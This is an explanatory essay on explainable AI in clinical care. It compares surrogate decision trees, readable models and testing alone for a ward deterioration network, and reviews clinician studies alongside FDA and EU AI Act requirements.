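| Biased model with heat map | 63.9% | −9.1 points |

Biased predictions did serious harm. The heat maps did not undo it, but they also did not make those predictions more convincing. Accuracy was about two points higher with the heat maps than without, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial is therefore strong evidence that these explanations failed to expose a faulty model. It is not an example of the white-box paradox, although people often cite it alongside studies that are.

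The clinicians seem to have had trouble working out the model's error from the heat map. The University of Michigan reports that some still diagnosed pneumonia when the map marked areas outside the lungs. To spot the error, they had to realize that the highlighted bones were a clue to the patient's age and that the model was using age as a shortcut. According to Healthcare Dive, nearly 67 percent of participants did not know a model could be systematically biased, so many had no reason to look for a shortcut. The researchers suggested that words might work better than pictures.

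A surrogate tree would show the shortcut in words, but only if its builders had given it the patient's age. Its first split might be whether the patient is 80 or over, which is much easier to understand than a bright patch on a collarbone. But doctors know that pneumonia is common in old people, so many would find the split sensible, and the model's reason would look no more suspicious than before.

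Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, studied the first step, whether doctors look at the explanations. Nineteen intensive-care doctors wore eye-tracking glasses in a simulated hospital room, where each treated six patients with sepsis, played by a mannequin. The doctors chose doses of fluid and a drug that raises blood pressure, saw a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system, and then confirmed or changed their doses. Two of the six suggestions were for dangerously high or low doses. Four explanations appeared beside every suggestion, including the five most influential measurements and a predicted change in the risk of death.

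The doctors' eyes rested on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the suggestion was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. The paper attributes almost all of the increase to the suggestion itself. Fixations on the explanations averaged 94 with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice. If those are averages for each of the four explanations, the explanations account for roughly 76 of the 258 extra fixations, which is more than the paper's wording implies. The study had only 19 doctors, too few to show whether they really looked at the explanations more when the advice was unsafe.

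For each patient, the explanations were identical whether the suggested dose was safe or unsafe, so doctors could not have used them to identify the dangerous dose, however closely they looked. The experiment tested whether doctors turn to explanations when advice looks wrong, not whether an explanation that revealed the error would have helped. Doctors' final doses of the blood-pressure drug were much further from the unsafe suggestions than from the safe ones (0.30 compared with 0.04 micrograms per kilogram per minute), probably because they knew what a reasonable dose was. They rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but the types they rated highly were not the ones they looked at most.

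In an experiment on choosing psychiatric drugs, researchers deliberately made some of the recommendations poor, and explanations also failed to protect clinicians from them. Nagendran and colleagues cite this experiment in their earlier study of sepsis doses.

### When the harm outweighs the help

An explanation that makes all advice more persuasive can still be worth having if most of the advice is right. Suppose 80 of a network's 100 predictions are right. Adding an explanation raises the share of right predictions that clinicians accept from 70 to 80 percent, and the share of wrong ones from 40 to 60 percent.

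| Predictions | Accepted without explanation | Accepted with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 80 right | 56 | 64 |
| 20 wrong | 8 | 12 |
| All 100 | 64 | 76 |

The explanation adds eight good acceptances and four bad ones. It does net harm if a bad acceptance does more than twice as much harm as a good one does good. A hospital that logged only how often clinicians accepted predictions would see a rise from 64 to 76 percent and might call the explanation a success even if it did net harm.

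The break-even ratio is:

(right predictions × rise in their acceptance) ÷ (wrong predictions × rise in their acceptance)

In this example, the explanation leads clinicians to accept (80 × 0.10) ÷ (20 × 0.20) = 2 additional correct predictions for each additional wrong one. If the network were right 90 times out of 100 and the explanation had the same effects, the ratio would be 4.5. If it were right only 60 times, the ratio would be 0.75, so the explanation would do harm even if accepting a wrong prediction hurt no more than accepting a correct one helped.

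The same calculation applies to the experiments, with changes in accuracy in place of changes in acceptance. For the Chinese medical students, the reasons would do net harm if losing a point of accuracy to wrong advice were more than about 3.5 times as bad as gaining a point from right advice was good. For the lay people looking at moles, comparing text with the bare prediction gives a threshold of about 3.7. Both thresholds depend on how often the AI was right, which the researchers partly controlled, so they would not apply to a less accurate model.

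How much harm a mistake does depends on what the prediction tells the clinician to do. On the surgical ward, accepting a false warning does far less harm than rejecting a true one, so a persuasive explanation beside a warning could do good overall even if most warnings were false. If an explanation had the effects in the invented example, then for every 100 high-risk warnings from Sepsis Watch, about 20 of them correct, clinicians would accept two more correct warnings and 16 more false ones. That would be worthwhile if accepting a correct warning did more than eight times as much good as accepting a false one did harm, as long as the extra false alarms did not lead staff to ignore the system.

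Accepting a wrong prediction is more dangerous when the prediction is reassuring. Suppose the network gives a low risk to a woman who is getting worse, and the tree shows a normal breathing rate, no extra oxygen and normal lactate. The doctor was worried by how the woman looked but decides to wait because of the three normal findings. The patient could die as a result, whereas accepting a correct low score would only have saved the doctor an examination. A hospital might reasonably want persuasive explanations for high scores but not for low ones.

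Rejecting correct predictions harms patients too. In the invented example, clinicians reject 24 correct predictions without the explanation and 16 with it. Some experiments have found that explanations improve decisions overall. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists had an average balanced accuracy of 79.9 percent when an AI system gave only its diagnoses and 82.7 percent when it also explained them. With the explanations, 34 of the dermatologists became more accurate, 20 became less accurate and 22 stayed the same.

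Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024), in *Explanations Considered Harmful*, found that misleading explanations led people to make mistakes even when the advice was right, which they call a halo effect. This matters for surrogate trees that copy a network poorly, because their reasons may count against a correct prediction as easily as they support a wrong one.

Other explanations have made little difference either way. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 percent with an AI system's predictions and to 88.5 percent with heat maps added, but the gain from the heat maps was not statistically significant. The review judged only eight of its studies, or 15.7 percent, to be at low risk of bias.

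None of these studies reports that a surrogate tree harmed a real patient. The participants judged photographs, tracings, written cases and a mannequin, and no surrogate tree is known to be used in routine care.

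## Should a hospital use the tree, explain the network, or do neither?

The surgical ward's hospital could replace the network with the tree, keep the network and show the tree beside its score, or show the score alone and rely on testing. Each option has serious defenders, though most of them write about medical AI or high-stakes decisions in general, not about surrogate trees. Some of their arguments are based on the idea that an explanation is a second model that imitates the first, so those arguments apply directly to surrogate trees.

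### Using only models that people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations should use readable models for high-stakes decisions from the start. If an explanation matched the network for every patient, the hospital could use the explanation and discard the network. Otherwise, the explanation is wrong for some patients, and the doctor can't tell which. Rudin notes that an explanation that agrees with a model 90 percent of the time is wrong 10 percent of the time, and concludes that people can then trust neither the explanation nor the model.

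The first half of this argument works for global surrogates but not for local trees. An exact tree like those Vidal and colleagues made from small forests could replace the forest, though it might have hundreds of end points. But even if a local tree matched the network for every patient similar to the man on the ward, the hospital would still need the network to build a tree for the next patient. The conclusion about trust is weaker too. The hospital can check how often the network's warnings come true without looking at any tree, so a poor surrogate is no evidence that the network predicts badly.

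Another of Rudin's arguments applies better to the ward. Doctors have to combine the score with things they know that are not in the record. If the tree makes the prediction, the doctor can see that it uses breathing rate but not pain, so she can allow for the pain herself. With a network that uses sixty inputs, she can't tell whether the man's painkillers have already lowered his score. Rudin's own example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of re-arrest. It doesn't use the seriousness of the current crime, and she suspects that many judges don't know this.

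Simple models also need fewer inputs, so fewer records contain a data-entry mistake. COMPAS needs more than 130 items, so if staff enter 1 percent of them wrongly, more than half of all forms will contain a mistake. At the same rate, about 45 percent of records with sixty items would contain one, compared with 3 percent for a path of three questions. However, a mistake in one of three answers is likely to change the prediction more than a mistake in one of sixty.

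Rudin argues that readable models need not be less accurate, contrary to common belief. When the data consist of meaningful items, such as ages and test results, she finds that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, performance differed by at most 1 percent between methods on a fixed set of data. The team gained more by reading the models to find and correct faults in the data. In one Florida county, three rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted re-arrest about as well as COMPAS.

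The medical evidence is less favourable, since the single trees in the Los Angeles study were less accurate than the boosted mimics. But those trees are a poor test of Rudin's position. She prefers programs that search for the best whole model, meaning the one with the lowest total of:

share of patients misclassified + λ × number of end points

With λ at 0.01, an extra end point is worth adding only if it corrects the classification of at least one patient in 100. The Los Angeles trees had no such limit, so their results don't show how accurate a carefully built small model could be. Rudin concedes that building one takes more computing and more expert time, and that many organisations have nobody trained to do it.

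Imaging is the hardest case for Rudin. A single pixel in a chest X-ray means nothing by itself, so there is no short list of questions to ask about the image. She accepts that deep networks are much better at reading images, but thinks developers can make them more interpretable without losing accuracy. The melanoma system that Chanda and colleagues tested is a partial example. A doctor can follow its last step, from named skin features to a diagnosis, but a network still has to find those features.

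One could also defend an inexact surrogate as a summary. Rudin partly agrees, and suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. On the ward, the screen could state that the network usually gives high scores to patients with fast breathing, a new need for oxygen and raised lactate. That would be true even if this man's 40 percent came mostly from the nurses' checks. The experiments described so far did not test whether clinicians would read a summary more cautiously than an explanation.

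### The pneumonia model and the asthma rule

The best-known medical case for readable models concerns pneumonia. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a 1990s project that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the low-risk ones at home. A neural network was the most accurate model, but a program that learned readable rules from the same records produced a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death.

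The rule described the records correctly. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and these patients died less often because of the extra treatment. A hospital that used the rule to send them home would have taken away the care that lowered their risk. The researchers reasoned that the network had probably learned the same pattern, along with others they couldn't see, and decided not to use the network on patients.

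The program learned the readable rules from the patients' outcomes, so they were not a surrogate. A small surrogate tree might have missed the problem. Most pneumonia patients don't have asthma, so a question about it might improve the tree's overall match with the network too little to be included among its seven or eight questions.

Caruana and colleagues used a model that adds up a separate contribution from each input and from some pairs of inputs, rather than a tree. A doctor can view each contribution as a graph. The model predicted about as well as the black boxes they compared it with. It also learned to predict lower risk for patients with asthma, but the researchers could see that part of the model and change it.

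This worked because someone could read the rule and also knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so the rule looked suspicious. A false rule that matched doctors' expectations could have stayed in the model. The sudden-death tree's question about past heart failure may be an example.

### Keeping the network and explaining it

If the network predicts better than any readable model the hospital can build, discarding it will deprive some patients of a warning. The hospital could instead keep the network and use surrogates to look for faults. The surrogates don't have to be exact copies, because a developer can test any suspicion on the network itself. For example, if the tree splits first on the number of nurses' checks, she can double that number in a few records and see whether the network's scores rise.

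Surrogates and feature scores have already helped in this way. In the ALS project, trees exposed the input that nearly revealed the outcome, and SHAP scores showed the Hartford team that their model kept flagging patients with do-not-resuscitate orders. Even Rudin partly supports this position. She describes a network that had learned to use the word "portable" on X-ray images, which indicated the type of machine, not the state of the lungs. She writes that an explanation of the network would have been enough to reveal this.

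However, a surrogate that looks normal is weaker evidence than one that looks wrong. For instance, a developer would not learn about the nurses' checks from the ward's tree.

Critics worry that tools made for developers will end up in front of clinicians, and the published studies suggest this happens easily. Che and colleagues built their mimics partly to check their networks, but the later conference abstract recommended the method to clinicians. The developers of the kidney-stone surrogate offered its rules for use at the bedside.

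Part of the reason is that researchers use the term "explainable AI" for work with different goals. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, observe that some projects aim to win users' trust, others to help developers find errors, and others to satisfy regulators. A doctor who can't query the network may need a better tree than a developer who can.

A hospital could avoid this by keeping the tree off the clinical screen. The doctor would then see the network's 40 percent with no reasons, as she would if the hospital relied on testing alone.

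### Relying on testing

Medicine often uses treatments before anyone knows how they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before researchers discovered how it relieves pain, because patients who took it felt better. In 2019 the philosopher Alex London compared black-box systems to such treatments. Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, summarise his view that medicine often succeeds by relying on tested associations without a firm causal model. He would therefore put accuracy ahead of explanation, and warns that demanding explanations could make systems perform worse and delay useful ones.

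Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, argue that present methods cannot reassure a doctor about an individual prediction. A heat map shows which part of a lung affected the result, but not which feature of that part mattered. The doctor has to guess, and she will tend to assume it was the feature she would have looked for. Ghassemi and her colleagues recommend thorough testing in different hospitals and groups of patients, and would keep explanations mainly for developers and auditors.

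Rudin makes much the same criticism of heat maps. In her example, a picture of a dog, the map supporting "Siberian husky" looks almost identical to the one supporting "transverse flute". She agrees with Ghassemi's team about what is wrong with explanations, but she would replace the black box, whereas they would test it.

Testing also has a weakness, because good average performance doesn't tell a doctor which patients the network misjudges. Suppose the network gave 400 past patients a risk of about 40 percent, and 160 of them deteriorated. The scores look perfectly calibrated. But 100 of these patients were breathing fast because of pain after surgery, and only ten of them deteriorated, compared with 150 of the other 300. The network's score was about four times the actual rate for the patients in pain and too low for the rest.

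The hospital could find this by analyzing patients in pain separately, if someone thought to do so, the records showed who was in pain, and there were enough of them. With 20 such patients and a 10 percent risk, the hospital would expect only two to deteriorate, too few to distinguish that risk from a 20 percent risk.

This is a good argument against relying on average results, but it doesn't favour the tree. The tree would show the doctor three familiar signs of illness and nothing to suggest that the man was an exception. Given the evidence that a plausible explanation can make a wrong prediction more convincing, she might do better with the score alone.

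The comparison with aspirin also has limits. An aspirin tablet is the same in every hospital, while a network's predictions can go wrong when a ward starts checking every patient hourly. Drug trials measure whether patients who take the drug do better, but an AUC from old records doesn't show that anyone benefited from a model's warnings. A hospital that wants to treat its network like a drug would have to study what happens to patients when clinicians use the network, and keep checking its predictions afterwards.

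Other philosophers object that accuracy is not enough. According to Mattioli and Pelillo, Christian Herzog argues that trust in a medical system also requires justification and accountability. Florian Boge and Axel Mosig want explanations to make causal claims that researchers can test and possibly disprove. A surrogate tree would not meet their standard either, because its questions show only which findings go with a high score, just as asthma went with survival.

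### The call to move beyond explainable AI

In a February 2026 position paper, Afroogh and 48 co-authors, including Ghassemi, propose that the field stop trying to win users' trust by explaining black boxes after the fact. Instead, qualified experts would test predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, using agreed procedures that could lead to certification. They also want research on how networks work internally, and systems designed around the needs of particular users.

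Their proposal is narrower than the title suggests. It applies to explanations that developers show users to make an opaque system seem trustworthy, which is the tree's purpose on the ward. They exclude models that are readable by design and accept that explanation tools can help with debugging.

They go too far in arguing that a surrogate is always either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. They reason that a completely faithful surrogate would mean the original was readable all along, but Vidal and colleagues' exact trees always match their forests, and some are far too large to read. For inexact trees, researchers can measure the match on new patients. Doubt about surrogates is justified on one point, because a fidelity score doesn't show whether the tree and the network rely on the same information.

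### Choosing for one ward

Rudin proposes two rules that would make this choice easier. The stricter one would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. The milder one would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. A hospital can apply the milder rule without a law by asking for that comparison before it buys.

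The comparison is most useful when the hospital counts patients. Suppose 40 patients on the ward deteriorate each month, and staff have time to follow up 100 warnings. If the network's 100 warnings include 28 of these patients and the readable model's include 27, the readable model is the better choice for most hospitals. Missing one more patient a month matters, but staff could check every prediction and notice when a rule had stopped making sense. If the readable model finds only 20, choosing it for its readability would mean missing eight more patients a month.

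In that case, the evidence favours keeping the network, testing it on the hospital's own patients and letting only the developers use the surrogate. No study has shown that clinicians give a surrogate's reasons less weight when it copies the network badly, so showing them a tree beside the network's score could cause harm that nobody on the ward would notice.

The best readable model may or may not be a surrogate. In both the Los Angeles and readmission studies, single trees trained to copy a network were better than single trees trained on outcomes, so distillation is worth trying. A hospital that uses the tree in place of the network should compare it with logistic regression and every other readable model on accuracy alone.

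### What the FDA asks

US law exempts some software that supports clinical decisions from regulation as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from monitors and laboratory instruments.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
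3. It gives a health professional recommendations, without replacing or directing the professional's judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

Black-box software that fails the fourth condition is still legal, but it counts as a medical device, so the FDA can oversee its safety and effectiveness. The guidance doesn't specify how a regulated device should explain its predictions. It also isn't binding, and developers may meet the conditions in other ways.

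The ward's network would almost certainly count as a device, even if it came with a perfectly faithful tree. The FDA's examples of devices include software that uses hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings to detect deterioration and alert staff, and software that raises an alarm for sepsis. The agency reasons that a professional making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. It adds that time pressure worsens automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion.

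Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA moved its rule about urgent decisions from the third condition to the fourth, but did not define when a decision is urgent. The FDA's examples give some idea of where urgency begins. It does not intend to enforce device rules on software that predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but the rules apply if the same software predicts a problem within the next 24 hours.

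An explanation could matter more for a slower decision, such as how often to see a heart patient over the next two years. For software that supports such decisions, the FDA recommends identifying the inputs, describing in plain language how the developers built and tested the algorithm, and showing information about the patient, including any missing data. It also wants the health care professional to understand how the software applied its logic to that patient.

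One of the agency's examples of software that fails is a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram and was trained on 100,000 cases. The decision isn't urgent, but the program doesn't adequately disclose its inputs, the make-up of its data or the main variables behind each recommendation. A surrogate tree might help identify the main variables, but it wouldn't help disclose the inputs or the make-up of the data.

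### What the EU AI Act asks

The EU AI Act does not require every clinical AI system to explain its reasoning, although this is a common claim. Its detailed duties cover only systems it classifies as high-risk, and even for those it requires something less specific than that.

In the Act's 2024 text, Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy and limits and, where applicable, information that helps explain its output. Article 14 requires human oversight by people who are able to understand what the system can and can't do, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly and override it. Neither article requires a list of reasons beside each prediction.

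Article 86 does give people a right to an explanation of some individual decisions. They can ask what part the AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were. But the right applies to systems on the list of sensitive uses in Annex III of the Act, which includes emergency triage of patients but not medical devices in general.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. However, those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The European Commission may relax some duties where product law already gives equal protection.

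Medical devices stayed within the high-risk rules despite industry lobbying. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that only a narrow group, such as some low-risk devices that manufacturers certify themselves, may be exempt. The ward's network would probably be high-risk, because it influences urgent treatment and would need an outside assessment.

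This could still change before 2028. In December 2025, the Commission proposed moving medical devices to another part of the Act. The Act would then apply to them only to a limited extent, according to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*. The German testing association TÜV-Verband has criticised the version adopted by the European Parliament's health committee, warning that exemptions from the Act could create new risks for patients. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on 25 November that the full Parliament would vote on the device reform in December.

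### Would a tree with 85 percent fidelity be enough?

Neither the FDA's guidance nor the articles on transparency and oversight set a minimum fidelity. If the tree has replaced the network, only the tree's accuracy matters.

A hospital could keep running the network and use the tree to explain it, but with 85 percent agreement, the two would disagree about 150 of every 1,000 patients. A doctor who follows the tree's path for one of those patients is reviewing the basis for a recommendation that the software didn't make. For the other 850, the tree gives the same answer as the network, but the network may have used different information to reach it. The FDA also recommends that the stated inputs include everything important, and the ward's tree leaves out the nurses' checks.

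The tree alone would therefore be a weak way to meet the FDA's fourth condition. Software for a slower decision might still meet the condition through its other disclosures, with the tree added. The percentage would be of little use to the agency, since a tree that never flags anyone can score higher.

Under the AI Act, a manufacturer could probably meet the duties on transparency and oversight without a surrogate, by giving the hospital clear instructions, evidence of accuracy and a way to override the system. Adding the tree could make compliance harder, because doctors might mistake its three answers for the network's reasons and so misinterpret the output, which Article 14 is meant to prevent. The manufacturer would at least need to disclose how often the tree and the network disagree, and for which patients. The Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying these articles,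 which could set a stricter standard.

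## What helps clinicians tell which predictions to override?

The doctor on the surgical ward could override well if she had some sign that the network's 40 percent was wrong. To help users spot such errors, researchers have tried reporting how a system did on similar cases, hiding predictions that are probably wrong, training users beforehand, and showing a second explanation. None of the tests described here showed clinicians a surrogate tree. Two used decision trees that users did not see, but these predicted when another model would be wrong or uncertain and did not copy its predictions.

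### Accuracy on similar cases

A local reliability signal shows how often a system has been right in cases like the current one, such as patients in pain after surgery. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026) recommends such signals to physicians, based on an experiment with 272 people. According to the abstract, showing a system's performance on similar past cases improved decisions, but stating its overall accuracy did not.

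The 272 people were not physicians. The same four researchers had already published the experiment as Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*. They recruited American adults through Prolific, a website for paid study participants, and asked them to judge whether people in California earned more than $80,000. Four of the five groups had help from a random forest that was right 80 percent of the time. The researchers produced the signal as follows:

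1. Record whether the forest was right about each person in its training data.
2. Grow a tree that uses the same personal details to predict whether the forest is right.
3. Treat everyone who reaches the same end point as similar, and work out how often the forest was right about them.
4. Show that percentage beside the forest's prediction.

The tree had 517 nodes, so participants saw only the percentage. Each person judged 40 cases.

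| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Prediction alone | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and the forest's confidence | 82.5% |
| Prediction and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. Anyone who accepted every prediction would have scored 80 percent, so the gain was modest. The forest's own confidence score, which needs no extra tree, did at least as well as the local signal.

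The 2026 abstract adds that the signal was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The original results don't support this. The researchers chose the eight wrong predictions so that the percentage was low for four and misleadingly high for the other four. Compared with seeing the prediction alone, seeing a low percentage cut the odds of accepting a wrong prediction by about 45 percent, but a high one raised them by nearly 90 percent. Confidence scores raised them even more, though the difference between the two signals could be due to chance.

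Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) found earlier, in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, that describing how an AI system performs on subgroups can improve the accuracy of people working with it. Their 225 participants judged reviews, satellite images and birds, so this evidence is not medical either.

The doctor on the ward could learn from a local signal that only ten of the last 100 patients with pain after surgery and a score like this man's had deteriorated. She would learn more from that than from the tree's three answers. But she could not tell from figures collected before the switch to hourly checks that the switch had inflated his score.

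### Withholding doubtful predictions

An auditor model hides predictions that it estimates are likely to be wrong. In *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) tested three auditors on emergency-department records from Nashville and Boston. The audited models were boosted trees that predicted which arriving patients would die or need intensive care, and which would return within 30 days of discharge. Two auditors learned to predict the audited model's errors, and the third to predict when that model would be uncertain.

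No clinician saw any of these predictions. The researchers took clinicians' own judgements from the triage scores and discharge decisions in the records, then simulated their responses with these rules:

- Clinicians change their minds only if the model predicts a worse outcome than they did.
- They then always accept the prediction if the patient is elderly, takes several medicines, has at least five chronic conditions or has a severe complaint. For anyone else, they accept it 20 percent of the time.
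- If the software hides the prediction, they keep their own judgement.

The rules have some basis in research, which has found that clinicians accept alerts more often for older and sicker patients and, for legal reasons, hesitate to dismiss a warning. Always accepting is still a strong assumption. The researchers found that varying the 20 percent had little effect on the results, but they did not test removing any of the rules. The table shows AUCs, with the range for the three auditors in the last column.

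| Task | Model alone | Clinicians alone | All predictions shown | Some withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Nashville | 0.868 | 0.772 | 0.796 | 0.773–0.784 |
| Triage, Boston | 0.881 | 0.804 | 0.837 | 0.806–0.811 |
| Discharge, Nashville | 0.814 | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.905–0.914 |
| Discharge, Boston | 0.829 | 0.927 | 0.821 | 0.885–0.917 |

Withholding some of the model's predictions helped at discharge, where the clinicians were better than the model. But switching the model off would have helped more in Boston and almost as much in Nashville. At triage, where the model was better, withholding predictions lost at least half the benefit of showing them.

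The last rule, that clinicians act as if there were no AI when a prediction is hidden, did not fully hold in a test with real clinicians. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. Some saw all the model's predictions. For the others, a message that the model was deferring to them replaced every wrong prediction and a few correct ones. The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide what to hide, so their auditor caught every error, which no real one could do. These are the results for the conditions with doubtful predictions:

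| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. Clinicians had to confirm beforehand that they understood the message was not a judgement about the patient, but some may still have read it as a sign that the condition was absent. Tiredness may also have contributed, because the cases without AI always came first. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used decision-support software and by 2 points among those who had. The study was too small to test that difference, and the experienced group also included more physicians.

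If an auditor hid the 40 percent on the ward, the doctor might take the gap on the screen as a reason to treat the pain and wait. That would be fine for this man but dangerous for a patient whose high score was correct.

### Training before use

*The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust* (Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a tutorial would help. Twenty Dutch radiologists learned about a system that finds small growths called nodules in lung scans and estimates whether they are cancerous. One tutorial used three example scans to explain the system's abilities and common errors. The other also asked questions and gave feedback on the answers. The radiologists then read seven scans, each before and after seeing the system's advice. Half of the radiologists also saw the nodules' size, solidity, edges and location as an explanation.

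The radiologists' average score on a test of what the system could and couldn't do rose from 5.7 to 8.6 out of 11 after the tutorials, with no significant difference between the two tutorials. Their scores didn't measurably improve further after they used the system. Neither the type of tutorial nor the explanation significantly affected how often they changed their assessments. Everyone had a tutorial, so the study can't show whether better understanding led to better use of the advice. Correct recommendations for follow-up rose from 94 to 100 out of 140 with the advice.

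Trust fell among the radiologists who saw explanations. Some had noticed that the system gave different cancer risks to nodules with the same listed features. Two radiologists, not the network, had written those features by hand, so the list could not show what the network had used. The participants had in effect found a sign of an unfaithful explanation by comparing patients. A doctor might do the same with a surrogate tree if two patients on the same path had very different network scores, though she would need to see both and remember the first.

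Hospitals could also train clinicians to make their own diagnosis before looking at the AI's. The physicians who diagnosed skin conditions seemed less deferential when they did this. But in *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomized trial, clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on final diagnoses and next steps than those who saw it second, though overall scores did not differ significantly. The AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so relying on it did little to lower clinicians' scores. With a less accurate system, the clinicians who saw its opinion second might do better.

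### When two explanations conflict

For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses who worked in Australian intensive care. The researchers showed them two patients whose deterioration a model had correctly predicted, each with two lists of the three main factors. For one patient, the first list began with the vital sign that later set off the alarm, and the second left it out. For the other patient, both lists included the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

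The conflict did not bother most participants as long as the prediction was accurate. They said they would examine the patient anyway, and three pointed out that different evidence can lead to the same decision. One senior nurse said she would take an alert seriously even if its explanation was poor. That is sensible, but it doesn't help anyone decide which alerts to override. Every prediction in the interviews was correct, and nobody had to make a decision about a real patient.

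When participants did choose between explanations, they tended to prefer those that matched their own reasoning. Ten of them also wanted explanations to focus on useful data such as trends in vital signs, rather than routine items such as length of stay. If a model relies on length of stay, leaving it out of the explanation would make the explanation more popular but less faithful to the model.

A second explanation may have more effect if it supports the opposite answer. Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023), in *Dissenting Explanations*, asked 178 online participants to tell real hotel reviews from fake ones. Participants agreed with fewer of the AI's wrong predictions when they also saw another model's opposing prediction and an explanation for it, but their overall accuracy did not change significantly. The researchers had chosen only reviews on which the two models disagreed, so participants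 could not use the presence of dissent to identify the wrong predictions. Seeing dissent may simply have made them doubt all the AI's predictions more.

### Fidelity for one branch of the tree

A surrogate tree makes two more measures possible, though a limited search found no test of either with clinicians. One is to report fidelity for the patient's own branch instead of the whole tree. The software would find past patients who reached the same end point of the tree as the current patient, excluding any used to grow the tree, and count how often the tree's risk was within, say, 10 percentage points of the network's. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Process Mining* (2020) did something similar outside medicine by calculating a separate R-squared for the tree fitted to each cluster of cases.

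In the earlier example of an end point with 100 patients, the tree gave everyone 25 percent, while the network gave 90 of them 20 percent and the other ten 70 percent, so the branch's fidelity would be 90 percent. But the network gave this man 40 percent, 15 points above the tree, so he is an exception, and showing 90 percent beside his path would be misleading. Many branches will also contain too few patients for a reliable figure. If the tree matched the network on 18 of 20 patients, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68 to 99 percent.

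Even an accurate fidelity score might not change the doctor's mind, because the doctors in Han and colleagues' study largely disregarded the displayed score and relied on whether the highlighted area made sense. A high score would also not be a reason to accept the prediction. *Faithful to What?* (2025) found that simple linear surrogates could closely match a network's outputs and still miss the patterns that made the network predict well.

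### Flagging disagreement between tree and network

The other measure compares the two models' scores for each patient, and hides the tree or adds a warning when they are too far apart. The doctor then has no percentage to interpret. Which patients are flagged depends on the rule. If the ward's alert threshold is 20 percent, the network's 40 percent and the tree's 25 percent would both trigger an alert for the man, so a rule that compared only the models' yes-or-no answers would not flag him. A rule that flagged gaps of more than 10 points would flag him, and the screen could then show only the network's score, or add that the tree gives 25 percent and does not explain the network's score.

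Such a flag would show that the explanation is poor, not that the prediction is wrong, because the tree learned from the network's scores and a gap usually means it copied them badly. Models trained separately on the true diagnoses are better suited to catching errors. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) used five such models to check a commercial system that detects bleeding in the brain. Across 2,919 scans, the commercial system was wrong in about 9 percent of the cases where all five models agreed with it and 35 percent of the cases analysed as partial agreement. These figures measure the commercial system's errors, not what radiologists did with the information.

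A doctor could do harm by treating disagreement between the surrogate tree and the network as a sign that the network is wrong. If the hospital kept the network because it predicts better than the tree, some of the network's most valuable warnings will be ones the tree fails to reproduce, and the doctor would discount them.

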